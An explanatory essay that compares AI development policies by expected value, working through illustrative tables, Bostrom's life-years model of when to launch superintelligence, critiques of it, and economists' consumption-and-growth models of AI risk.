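# Comparing risky AI policies by expected value across many possible futures

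## Policies, futures and values: what an expected-value comparison needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one. Governments and AI companies must choose whether to build it soon, build it later or do without it, before anyone knows how each choice would turn out. One way to choose is to compare the policies by expected value. For each policy, the analyst lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a value and a probability, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds the results. Insurers and medical planners routinely use this method, but with advanced AI the possible outcomes range from the end of most diseases to human extinction, and the parties disagree about both the probabilities and the values.

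Positions on AI policy in 2026 differ widely. In October 2025 a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025; statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to outlaw superintelligence and to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for less. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on making AI systems reliably do what people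 intend. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks that is far too short and calls for many years of slowdown, starting with a pause, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a qualified case for speed. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and often favours a fast approach with a brief pause at the end. The company OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though it also wants limits on how far superintelligence outstrips people.

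### The parts of the calculation

A policy is a course of action on AI development. The running example has three policies. Proceed means building superintelligence as fast as is practical. Delay means building it after a slowdown that leaves time for more safety research. Forgo means never building it, under a ban that holds everywhere.

Real proposals fit these labels only roughly. Amodei wants a short Delay and says that pacing does not mean halting. The signatories of the 2025 statement want a ban but attach conditions for lifting it, so their proposal amounts to a Delay of unknown length. Sanders and Casar combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on lesser systems. A conditional plan also counts as one policy. For example, Lifland wants the United States to pause and negotiate with China, and to resume development only if the talks fail, as slowly as it can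 without losing to China.

The expected value of a ban also depends on what the ban covers. The early summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, the definition was a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The first definition would cover an AI system that only matched human performance, but the second might not.

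A future is one complete way the unknown facts could be, including what would follow from each policy. An outcome is what results from a given policy in a given future. Each future has a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is, and the probabilities of all the futures add up to 1. A valuation assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the distances between the numbers carry meaning. The expected value of a policy is then the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

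EV(policy) = p(S1) × v(policy in S1) + p(S2) × v(policy in S2) + …

where S1, S2 and so on are the futures, p is probability and v is value.

### A table of three policies and four futures

Suppose that Proceed and Delay can each end only in flourishing or catastrophe. Catastrophe here means existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Two possible endings for each of two policies make four combinations, which are the four futures.

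- S1, probability 0.50: superintelligence is safe whenever anyone builds it.
- S2, probability 0.25: it is safe only if its builders delay.
- S3, probability 0.15: it brings catastrophe whenever anyone builds it.
- S4, probability 0.10: it brings catastrophe only if careful developers delay, because a less careful developer gets there first.

Each future corresponds to a position in the public debate. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two relies on S2. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, which is a reason to move some of that probability to S3, at least for a delay that short. S4 is the usual objection to any slowdown by one country alone. Lifland grants that the American lead over China is nowhere near many years, and concludes that a slowdown as long as he wants probably requires an international agreement.

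The table below uses a first set of values, valuation A, which assigns 0 to catastrophe, 40 to a continued world without superintelligence, 90 to flourishing that arrives late, and 100 to flourishing that arrives early. All the numbers, including the probabilities, are round figures chosen to show how the method works, not estimates.

| Policy | S1 (0.50) | S2 (0.25) | S3 (0.15) | S4 (0.10) | Expected value |
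|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | early flourishing, 100 | catastrophe, 0 | catastrophe, 0 | early flourishing, 100 | 60 |
| Delay | late flourishing, 90 | late flourishing, 90 | catastrophe, 0 | catastrophe, 0 | 67.5 |
| Forgo | continued world, 40 | continued world, 40 | continued world, 40 | continued world, 40 | 40 |

Proceed is worth 100 in S1 and S4, so its expected value is 0.50 × 100 + 0.10 × 100 = 60. Delay is worth 90 in S1 and S2, so its expected value is 0.50 × 90 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5. Forgo is worth 40 whatever happens. On these numbers, Delay is best.

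Subtracting Proceed's value from Delay's in each column shows why Delay comes out ahead. In S1, Delay scores 10 points lower, which at probability 0.50 subtracts 5 from its expected advantage. In S2, it scores 90 points higher, which at probability 0.25 adds 22.5. In S3, the two policies do equally badly, so the difference is zero. In S4, Delay turns flourishing into catastrophe and scores 100 points lower, which at probability 0.10 subtracts 10. Delay's expected value is therefore higher by 22.5 − 5 − 10 = 7.5. The choice between the two policies depends mostly on S2 and S4. The chance that superintelligence is fatal in any case doesn't affect that choice and matters only to someone who is also considering Forgo.

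The bottom row is the most simplified of the three. It assumes that a ban works, so the careless developer in S4 never builds anything either. A national law could not ensure this, so the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a direction to seek international agreements. The row also makes a world without superintelligence look safe. Bostrom objects that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", since people would go on dying and other dangers would remain. The table can account for this if the 40 is an average. For example, a world without superintelligence might be worth 50 if it continues and 0 if some other catastrophe ends it. With a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 40.

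### What the numbers in a valuation mean

The choice of 0 for catastrophe is arbitrary. An analyst who prefers the continued world as the baseline can subtract 40 from every value, which makes catastrophe −40, the continued world 0, late flourishing 50 and early flourishing 60. The expected values also drop by 40, to 20 for Proceed, 27.5 for Delay and 0 for Forgo, so their order is the same. Doubling all the values would double the expected values and also preserve the order. In general, if every value v becomes a × v + b, with a greater than zero, every expected value E becomes a × E + b, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the order stays the same.

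Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but switching between them doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Percentage differences, however, depend on where zero is set. On valuation A, Delay's total is 12.5 per cent higher than Proceed's. Once we subtract 40 from each total, Delay's is 37.5 per cent higher, although nothing about the world or anyone's preferences has changed. Only the ratios between gaps stay the same. The gap between Delay and Proceed is 7.5 and the gap between Proceed and Forgo is 20, and the first remains three-eighths of the second on every permitted version of the scale.

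Stretching some distances between values more than others can change which policy wins. Suppose late flourishing is worth 75 instead of 90. The four outcomes still rank, from worst to best, as catastrophe, the continued world, late flourishing and early flourishing. But Delay falls to 0.75 × 75 = 56.25, and Proceed wins with 60. The two policies tie when late flourishing is worth 80. If late flourishing stays at 90 but the continued world rises from 40 to 70, the ranking is again unchanged, and Forgo wins with 70. Each of the three policies can therefore have the highest expected value even when everyone ranks the outcomes the same way.

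So the distances need a meaning that people can check against their own judgement, and decision theorists usually define them using gambles. On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and early flourishing is 100, putting late flourishing at 90 means it is exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of early flourishing with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who holds valuation A would therefore accept up to a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid the wait. Likewise, someone who puts the continued world at 40 would accept almost a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe to escape a future without superintelligence. Many people would call that reckless, and they should give the continued world a higher number.

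### Why the probabilities stay fixed when the policy changes

The four probabilities in the table are the same for every policy because each future already includes what would happen under Proceed, under Delay and under Forgo. Choosing a policy selects a row. It does not alter the facts that determine which column the world is in, such as how hard the safety problem is and how close behind the careless developer is. The chance of catastrophe does change with the policy, which is the point of delaying. It is 0.40 under Proceed (S2 and S3 together), 0.25 under Delay (S3 and S4) and, by assumption, zero under Forgo.

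In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He holds that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. The table is consistent with this view. His objection applies to a cruder calculation, with one column for "AI turns out safe" and another for "AI turns out badly". If the first column has a probability of 0.60 for every policy, Proceed scores 60 and Delay scores 0.60 × 90 = 54. Delay cannot win this comparison at any probability, because the analyst has left out its purpose, which is to reduce the risk. Amodei's argument also implies that the table needs more rows. If how AI is built matters as much as when, then Proceed with outside inspectors inside the companies and Proceed without them are different policies and should have separate rows.

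The alternative is to drop the shared futures and give each policy its own probabilities. Proceed then has a 0.60 chance of early flourishing and a 0.40 chance of catastrophe, Delay has a 0.75 chance of late flourishing and a 0.25 chance of catastrophe, and Forgo is certain to lead to the continued world. The expected values are still 60, 67.5 and 40. Many people find this form easier because they don't have to judge what would have happened under a policy that wasn't chosen, which no one can observe.

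Comparing only the success rates loses information, because 0.60 and 0.75 fit many different tables. In one, S1 has probability 0.60, S2 0.15, S3 0.25 and S4 zero, so delay never causes a catastrophe that speed would have avoided. In another, S1 has probability 0.35, S2 0.40, S3 zero and S4 0.25, so delay causes such a catastrophe one time in four. Each policy has the same expected value in both tables. A decision rule can distinguish the tables if it compares policies future by future, based on how much worse each does than the best available policy.

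### Four requirements

The method needs a full list of futures, a probability for each, finite values, and a common scale for everything that matters.

The list of futures must cover every possibility without overlap, and leaving one out can distort the comparison more than a bad estimate. Removing S2 from the table and spreading its probability proportionally over the other three raises Proceed to 80 and lowers Delay to 60. Removing S4 instead puts Delay ahead by 75 to about 56. Something similar happens in debate when one side talks only about foreign rivals and the other only about unfinished safety research. Adding a policy can also lengthen the list. An internationally agreed delay might succeed in some cases where a delay by one country fails, so the analyst would have to split S4 in two.

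The probabilities can't be based on a track record, because nobody has been through this transition before, and the verdict is sensitive to them. If five percentage points move from S2 to S4, Proceed beats Delay by 65 to 63. If ten points move from S2 to S3, as they might for someone who shares Lifland's doubts about short delays, Proceed wins by 60 to 58.5 (Lifland's own remedy would be a longer delay, which is another row). Informed people differ by much more than this. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the Sanders bill and speaks only for himself, said in a statement that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. That presumably means a probability above one half, compared with 0.40 in the table. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

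Values must be finite because infinite values can make differences in probability irrelevant. If flourishing had infinite value, Proceed and Delay would both have infinite expected value, and a 0.75 chance of success would be no better than a 0.60 chance, or even a one-in-a-billion chance.

The common scale is perhaps the hardest to supply. Amodei writes about cures for disease, economic growth and the danger of authoritarian states getting AI first. OpenAI emphasises individual agency and human control over the future. Giving early flourishing a single value of 100 means weighing all of these against one another and deciding whose lives count. Someone who cares only about people alive today will rate late flourishing lower, since many of those people would die during the wait, while someone who also counts the generations that might follow will rate it very near 100, because a few years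 are small beside so long a future. Since the break-even point is 80, the choice between Proceed and Delay can depend entirely on whose lives are counted.

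## Models that count years of life

Bostrom calculates how long a delay can last before it does more harm than good to people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out anyone whose existence depends on the choice, and values each outcome by the number of years that living people can expect to have left. Because he measures value in years, he can use death rates to work out how much a continued world is worth, whereas the illustrative table relied on judgement to assign it points.

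### Launching at once or never

The simplest version compares two policies. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine can hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People who face that risk every year, and no more, live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Writing x for the probability of failure, launching gives more expected years than never launching when

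(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 expected years, two more than the 40 people would have had anyway.

The general form allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). At a constant death rate, the average remaining life is 1 divided by the rate. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Never launching is therefore worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, and rearranging the comparison gives the formula. The limit is 97.1 per cent if life after the launch is no better than now, and 98.6 per cent if it is twice as good. The limit is much lower if superintelligence does not cure ageing.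 If it adds only 20 years, raising the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, Bostrom gives a limit of 33.3 per cent at equal quality and 66.7 per cent if life is twice as good.

In the illustrative table, counting years of life rules out Forgo for almost any probabilities. Early flourishing is worth 1,400 years and the continued world is worth 40 years, so on a scale from 0 to 100 the continued world drops from 40 points to about 3. Proceed has a 0.60 chance of success, so it scores 840 years, compared with 40 for Forgo. We can't score Delay without knowing how long it lasts.

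### When to launch

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying meanwhile. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be p0 if the launch took place today and falls steadily as safety research advances, so that after t years it is

p(t) = p0 × e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the speed of safety progress. With λ = 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth of its current level each year. The expected remaining years of someone alive today, if the launch comes at time t, are then

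E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting costs as much as it gains. Per year of further delay, a fraction m0 of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of 1/m1 years. In return, the risk falls by λ × p, which is also worth 1/m1 years for each unit of risk, and people live one more year of ordinary life. The two sides balance when

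m0 × (1 − p) / m1 = λ × p / m1 + 1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ)

While the risk is above p*, waiting is better. Once it is at or below p*, people should launch.

With a starting risk of 50 per cent and λ = 0.1, the first year of delay loses 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 17.5 expected years per person and gains 71, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the easy reductions in risk are used up, and the loss grows because people who die while waiting miss a safer launch. The gain and loss are equal, at about 28 years each, when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.125, or 19.4 per cent, which takes about 9.45 years. Launching then gives 899 expected years per person, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

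In his Appendix A, Bostrom states the same result as a date:

t* = (1/r) × ln( p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

Bostrom's r is λ, and if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. He measures safety progress by how far the risk falls over a full year, so his 10 per cent corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With that adjustment, the risk at launch is 18.6 per cent and the wait is 9.4 years, which matches his table. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table has 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. This looks like a copying error, because the cell beside it, for 80 per cent, also has 14.3.

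Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom's table gives an immediate launch when the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, a wait of 9.4 years at 10 per cent, 3.9 years at 50 per cent and 1.7 years at 90 per cent. When progress is fast, p* is low, so the risk has to fall a long way, but it falls quickly. When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the deaths in that year. As λ approaches zero, p* rises to 1 − m1/m0, which is the 97 per cent threshold from the launch-or-never test. A starting risk of 50 per cent is already well below that, so there is no reason to wait. The longest wait the formula can give for that starting risk is about 9.6 years, when λ is near 0.08. Waits of many decades require a much higher starting risk. At 99 per cent, with progress of 0.1 per cent a year, Bostrom gets 58.1 years.

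The figure of 1,400 years hardly affects the timing. If people lived for ever after a successful launch, m1 would be zero and p* in the worked example would rise only from 19.4 to 20 per cent. If they lived 60 years instead, p* would fall to 6.7 per cent and the wait would double to about 20 years. The timing therefore depends much more on whether superintelligence ends ageing than on how long people live once it has.

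Suppose Delay in the illustrative table has a 0.75 chance of success whatever its length. A five-year delay then gives 931 expected years, more than Proceed's 840, while a ten-year delay gives 827. The two policies tie at a delay of about 9.3 years. In practice, a longer delay should also improve safety, and the formula for p* includes this effect.

### The same calculation for humanity's survival

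Among the earlier work that Bostrom cites is a timing model by Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) Binder's aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with a safe superintelligence. The danger in waiting is then not that individuals die but that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out first. If that background risk is μ (mu) a year, the chance of success from a launch at time t is

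e^(−μt) × (1 − p(t))

and it is greatest when the launch risk has fallen to μ/(μ + λ). This is the formula for p* with μ in place of m0 and with m1 set to zero.

Individuals die at 2.5 per cent a year on Bostrom's assumptions, while a background extinction risk might be 0.1 per cent a year. With that extinction risk and λ = 0.1, Binder's formula gives a launch once the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. So nearly all of the difference between 19 per cent and 1 per cent comes from the choice of what to protect. The formula also shows why national leaders might be in more of a hurry than humanity as a whole should be. A government that sees a 1 per cent yearly risk to its own survival, and cares about nothing else, would launch at a risk of 9 per cent.

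### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom next relaxes the assumption that every year of life counts equally. The table shows how long it is best to wait in his model when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
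| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom considers only pure impatience here, since the model already includes the chance of dying before the later years arrive. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year removes most of the value of living for centuries. A life expectancy of 1,400 years then counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years as about 18, so success is less than twice as good as the status quo instead of 35 times as good. In the launch-or-never test, the tolerable risk drops from 97 to 44 per cent, so the higher figure depends on having no impatience. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety research is making no progress, it is best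 to launch at once in the undiscounted model, but never to launch at a 3 per cent discount rate.

A better life after launch favours launching sooner, because waiting postpones something good. If life is ten times as good instead of twice, the 6.7-year wait in the middle column falls to 4.1 years. But the effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life, and with these settings the wait never drops below about 3.6 years. Quality of life also changes how impatience affects the wait. In the version that counts only life-years, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the same wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. When life after launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

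Risk aversion over life-years means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one with the same average number of years. Bostrom models it by valuing x discounted, quality-weighted years at

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

with γ (gamma) at 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. Values then grow as x to the power 0.74, so twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with this γ would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. They would accept it if the chance of winning rose to 60 per cent, however, which many people would consider a reckless bet. On the launch-or-never test without discounting, this curve lowers the tolerable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent. Bostrom's finding that risk aversion doesn't radically change the picture is thus a finding about quite mild risk aversion. It also stretches the estimates a long way, because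 nobody has ever faced a real choice about living for a thousand years.

### Moving fast and pausing late

The model so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to come in phases. Before anyone has AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects a burst of rapid progress, followed by a slowdown once the easy problems run out.

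One of Bostrom's scenarios starts when the AI system already exists. The risk of launching it falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. When the model includes discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion, the best pause is 0.3 years (3.6 months) for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the assumed progress slows down. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends heavily on the guess that fast progress lasts a little over a year. Bostrom gives reasons for that pattern but no measurements. The launch is also still dangerous after a short pause, since a starting risk of 50 per cent only falls to about 26 per cent after 1.3 years.

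The phases also give developers a reason to reach AGI sooner. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by only 5 per cent a year until then. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, and today's risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan in Bostrom's table is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. The launch would come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If today's risk is 80 per cent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

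He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ship can cross open water quickly but has to slow down near the dock, where a mistake does the most damage and the crew can see what is ahead. For AI, this means moving quickly until a system is capable enough to launch, then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

### Testing instead of fixing a date

A government that chooses a launch date in advance can't use anything it learns on the way, so Bostrom adds safety tests. When the system first exists, its true risk of causing catastrophe is unknown. It could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, with an average of 50 per cent. The developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's probability of failing equals its risk at that moment.

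These tests are crude, but a single result can still change a decision. The average risk has fallen to 40 per cent by the time of the first test. On these assumptions, a pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from a distant date, comparing at each step the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence.

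Under the resulting policy, the length of the wait depends on the test results. When progress after the first burst is 5 per cent a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1 per cent, 4.9 years if it was 50 per cent and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent. Tests can shorten or lengthen the average wait. When the later progress is 10 per cent a year, they cut it from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk at launch, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. If the same system is still five years away, they lengthen the average wait after its arrival from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Expected utility, meaning the average value after allowing for risk aversion, rises by about 3 per cent in the first case and about 2 per cent in the second. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

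The illustrative table shows how much a better test could be worth. With a flawless test of whether launching now would be safe, the plan "proceed if safe, otherwise delay" would lead to early flourishing in S1 and S4, late flourishing in S2, and catastrophe only in S3. On valuation A, it scores 60 + 22.5 = 82.5, compared with 67.5 for Delay. The advantage disappears if the people in charge would launch whatever the result, a problem Bostrom also points out.

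### Who gains from an early launch

The average of 40 remaining years covers people with very different life expectancies, and their best launch dates differ too. With λ = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone who can expect 10 more years does best with a launch in under a month, when the risk is still almost 50 per cent, while someone with 60 years left does best by waiting 13 years, until the risk is below 14 per cent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should generally prefer an earlier date.

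Many methods for ranking public policies give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, an approach that philosophers call prioritarianism. This weighting shortens the best wait, though Bostrom argues only for the direction of the change and gives no table of its size. The old and the sick have little time to wait for better odds. The poor also tend to have fewer years left, because people in poor countries have a shorter remaining life on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

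Whether giving priority to the worse-off shortens or lengthens the best wait before launch depends on who counts as worse-off. On one view, a 20-year-old has a stronger claim than an 80-year-old, who has already had plenty of life. In Bostrom's "full cup" version of this view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. Superintelligence then offers a smaller benefit, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which successful medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

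### How a pause can go wrong

The formulas assume that one person can set the launch date. No one can, and Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than no pause. If a pause comes too early, people may see it as pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries, as in S4 of the illustrative table. An exemption for national security would shift development towards the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, leaving no time to adapt.

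He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It is also short, since he estimates the current lead at a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of the dangers above. An international ban could stop development from moving elsewhere if inspectors can verify compliance, but with nowhere left for development to continue, the ban could quietly become permanent.

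The danger that a delay becomes permanent matters a lot when the unit is years of life. In the illustrative table, a five-year delay is worth 931 years and Proceed is worth 840, but a permanent delay is worth only 40. Proceed therefore has the higher expected value if the chance that the delay becomes permanent is more than about one in ten. Someone who rates a continued world at 40 points out of 100, as in valuation A, would be less troubled by the same chance.

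### Objections to counting years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom says that Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking about AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper alarming. His three main complaints are that it leaves out future generations, measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want, and never mentions consent. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand-year life, would not say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also expects the narrow assumptions to serve as an excuse, because the paper can encourage haste while Bostrom says that he was only exploring one point of view.

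Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion of the paper. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he holds it all things considered. He says it might be one part of a better view, and that a hard problem is easier to study one part at a time. On consent, he argues that one can work out what a policy would do for people without saying who should choose it, just as a surgeon's patient makes the final decision but still benefits from knowing the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about how people will use it. The abstract says that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", and a policymaker could easily quote that without the assumptions. Some of the most alarming results also depend heavily on those assumptions. Haggstrom points to cases where an immediate launch is best even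 at a risk of 95 per cent, but Bostrom's table has no such cases with a 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A reader pointed out that if a 97 per cent risk of everyone dying is just under the limit, the launch-or-never test permits taking it for a small chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. The test must then also permit killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live that long, because each person's expected years are the same in both cases before anyone knows who will survive. Almost everyone would call the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it usually leaves no one alive.

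One reply in the discussion was that 97 per cent is only the risk at which expected years are equal. The test isn't meant to show that this risk is acceptable, and a person can have other reasons to refuse it. This seems right, but it means that passing the test is at most one consideration in favour of launching, because a sum of expected years leaves out whether anyone has a right not to be killed and whether humanity continues. The same reader noted that the timing model allows large risks too. If a starting risk of 50 per cent falls by 5 per cent a year, the best launch comes when it is still 32 per cent. Treating failure as zero years is also a simplification, and could make the tolerable risk look too low or too high. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the tolerable risk. Other readers worried about outcomes worse than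 death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the tolerable risk would drop from 97 per cent to about 49.

Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, people would lose less by waiting. In the worked example, if remaining life expectancy without superintelligence rose from 40 years to 100, the formula for p* would put the launch at a risk of about 8 per cent, after nearly 18 years. Bostrom accepts the principle and tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. For a starting risk of 50 per cent in the first phased scenario, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also cut to 1.5 per cent. He doubts that death rates will fall like this soon, because new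 treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He also thinks that any sharp change in death rates around that time is more likely to be a rise, for example through new bioweapons. The critics are still partly right, because he never says how probable a medical breakthrough is, and the main tables leave it out.

The last objection is that people care about more than their own years, and many would put their grandchildren's safety ahead of a longer life for themselves. Bostrom replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live to see a successful launch, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. That reply works for living relatives but doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after them. He leaves that concern to an impersonal analysis, like the one in which he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile. In the discussion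 he also doubted that voters and governments give much weight to distant generations. A critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

Even a modest concern for future people would change the timing. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the worked example, they would accept 809 expected years instead of 899. The launch could then be delayed by almost 20 years instead of about 9.4, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 7 per cent instead of 19.

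## Models that count consumption and growth

Superintelligence might make people much richer as well as longer-lived. Economists measure how rich people are by their consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. In economists' models, an imaginary planner adds up the well-being that people get from consumption, now and in the future, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total. This approach is closer to the impersonal view than to Bostrom's person-affecting one, because it also counts people who are not yet born.

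### What extra wealth is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the planner's total as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) dt

where the integral runs from now into the unlimited future. C(t) is consumption at time t. The function u turns consumption into well-being, which economists call utility, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

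or ln C when θ is exactly 1. The unit of consumption is bare subsistence. At C = 1 utility is zero, which is also the value the planner gives to being dead.

The parameter θ (theta) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. At θ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and every doubling closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1. Someone who consumes 100 times the subsistence level already has 0.99 units of utility, so further consumption can add at most 0.01. The ceiling is 1/(θ − 1) for any θ above 1, and there is no ceiling when θ is 1 or less.

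Bostrom's curve for years of life has the same shape, with a parameter of only 0.26. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Much of this work builds on a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Once people switch the AI off, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

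To weigh lives against growth, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. A typical American figure is 10 million dollars for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or 250,000 dollars a year. Average consumption is about 40,000 dollars, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

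δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth rate. At the start the cost is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and the benefit is 0.10, so the planner switches the AI on. People then get richer, and their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. The planner switches the AI off when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

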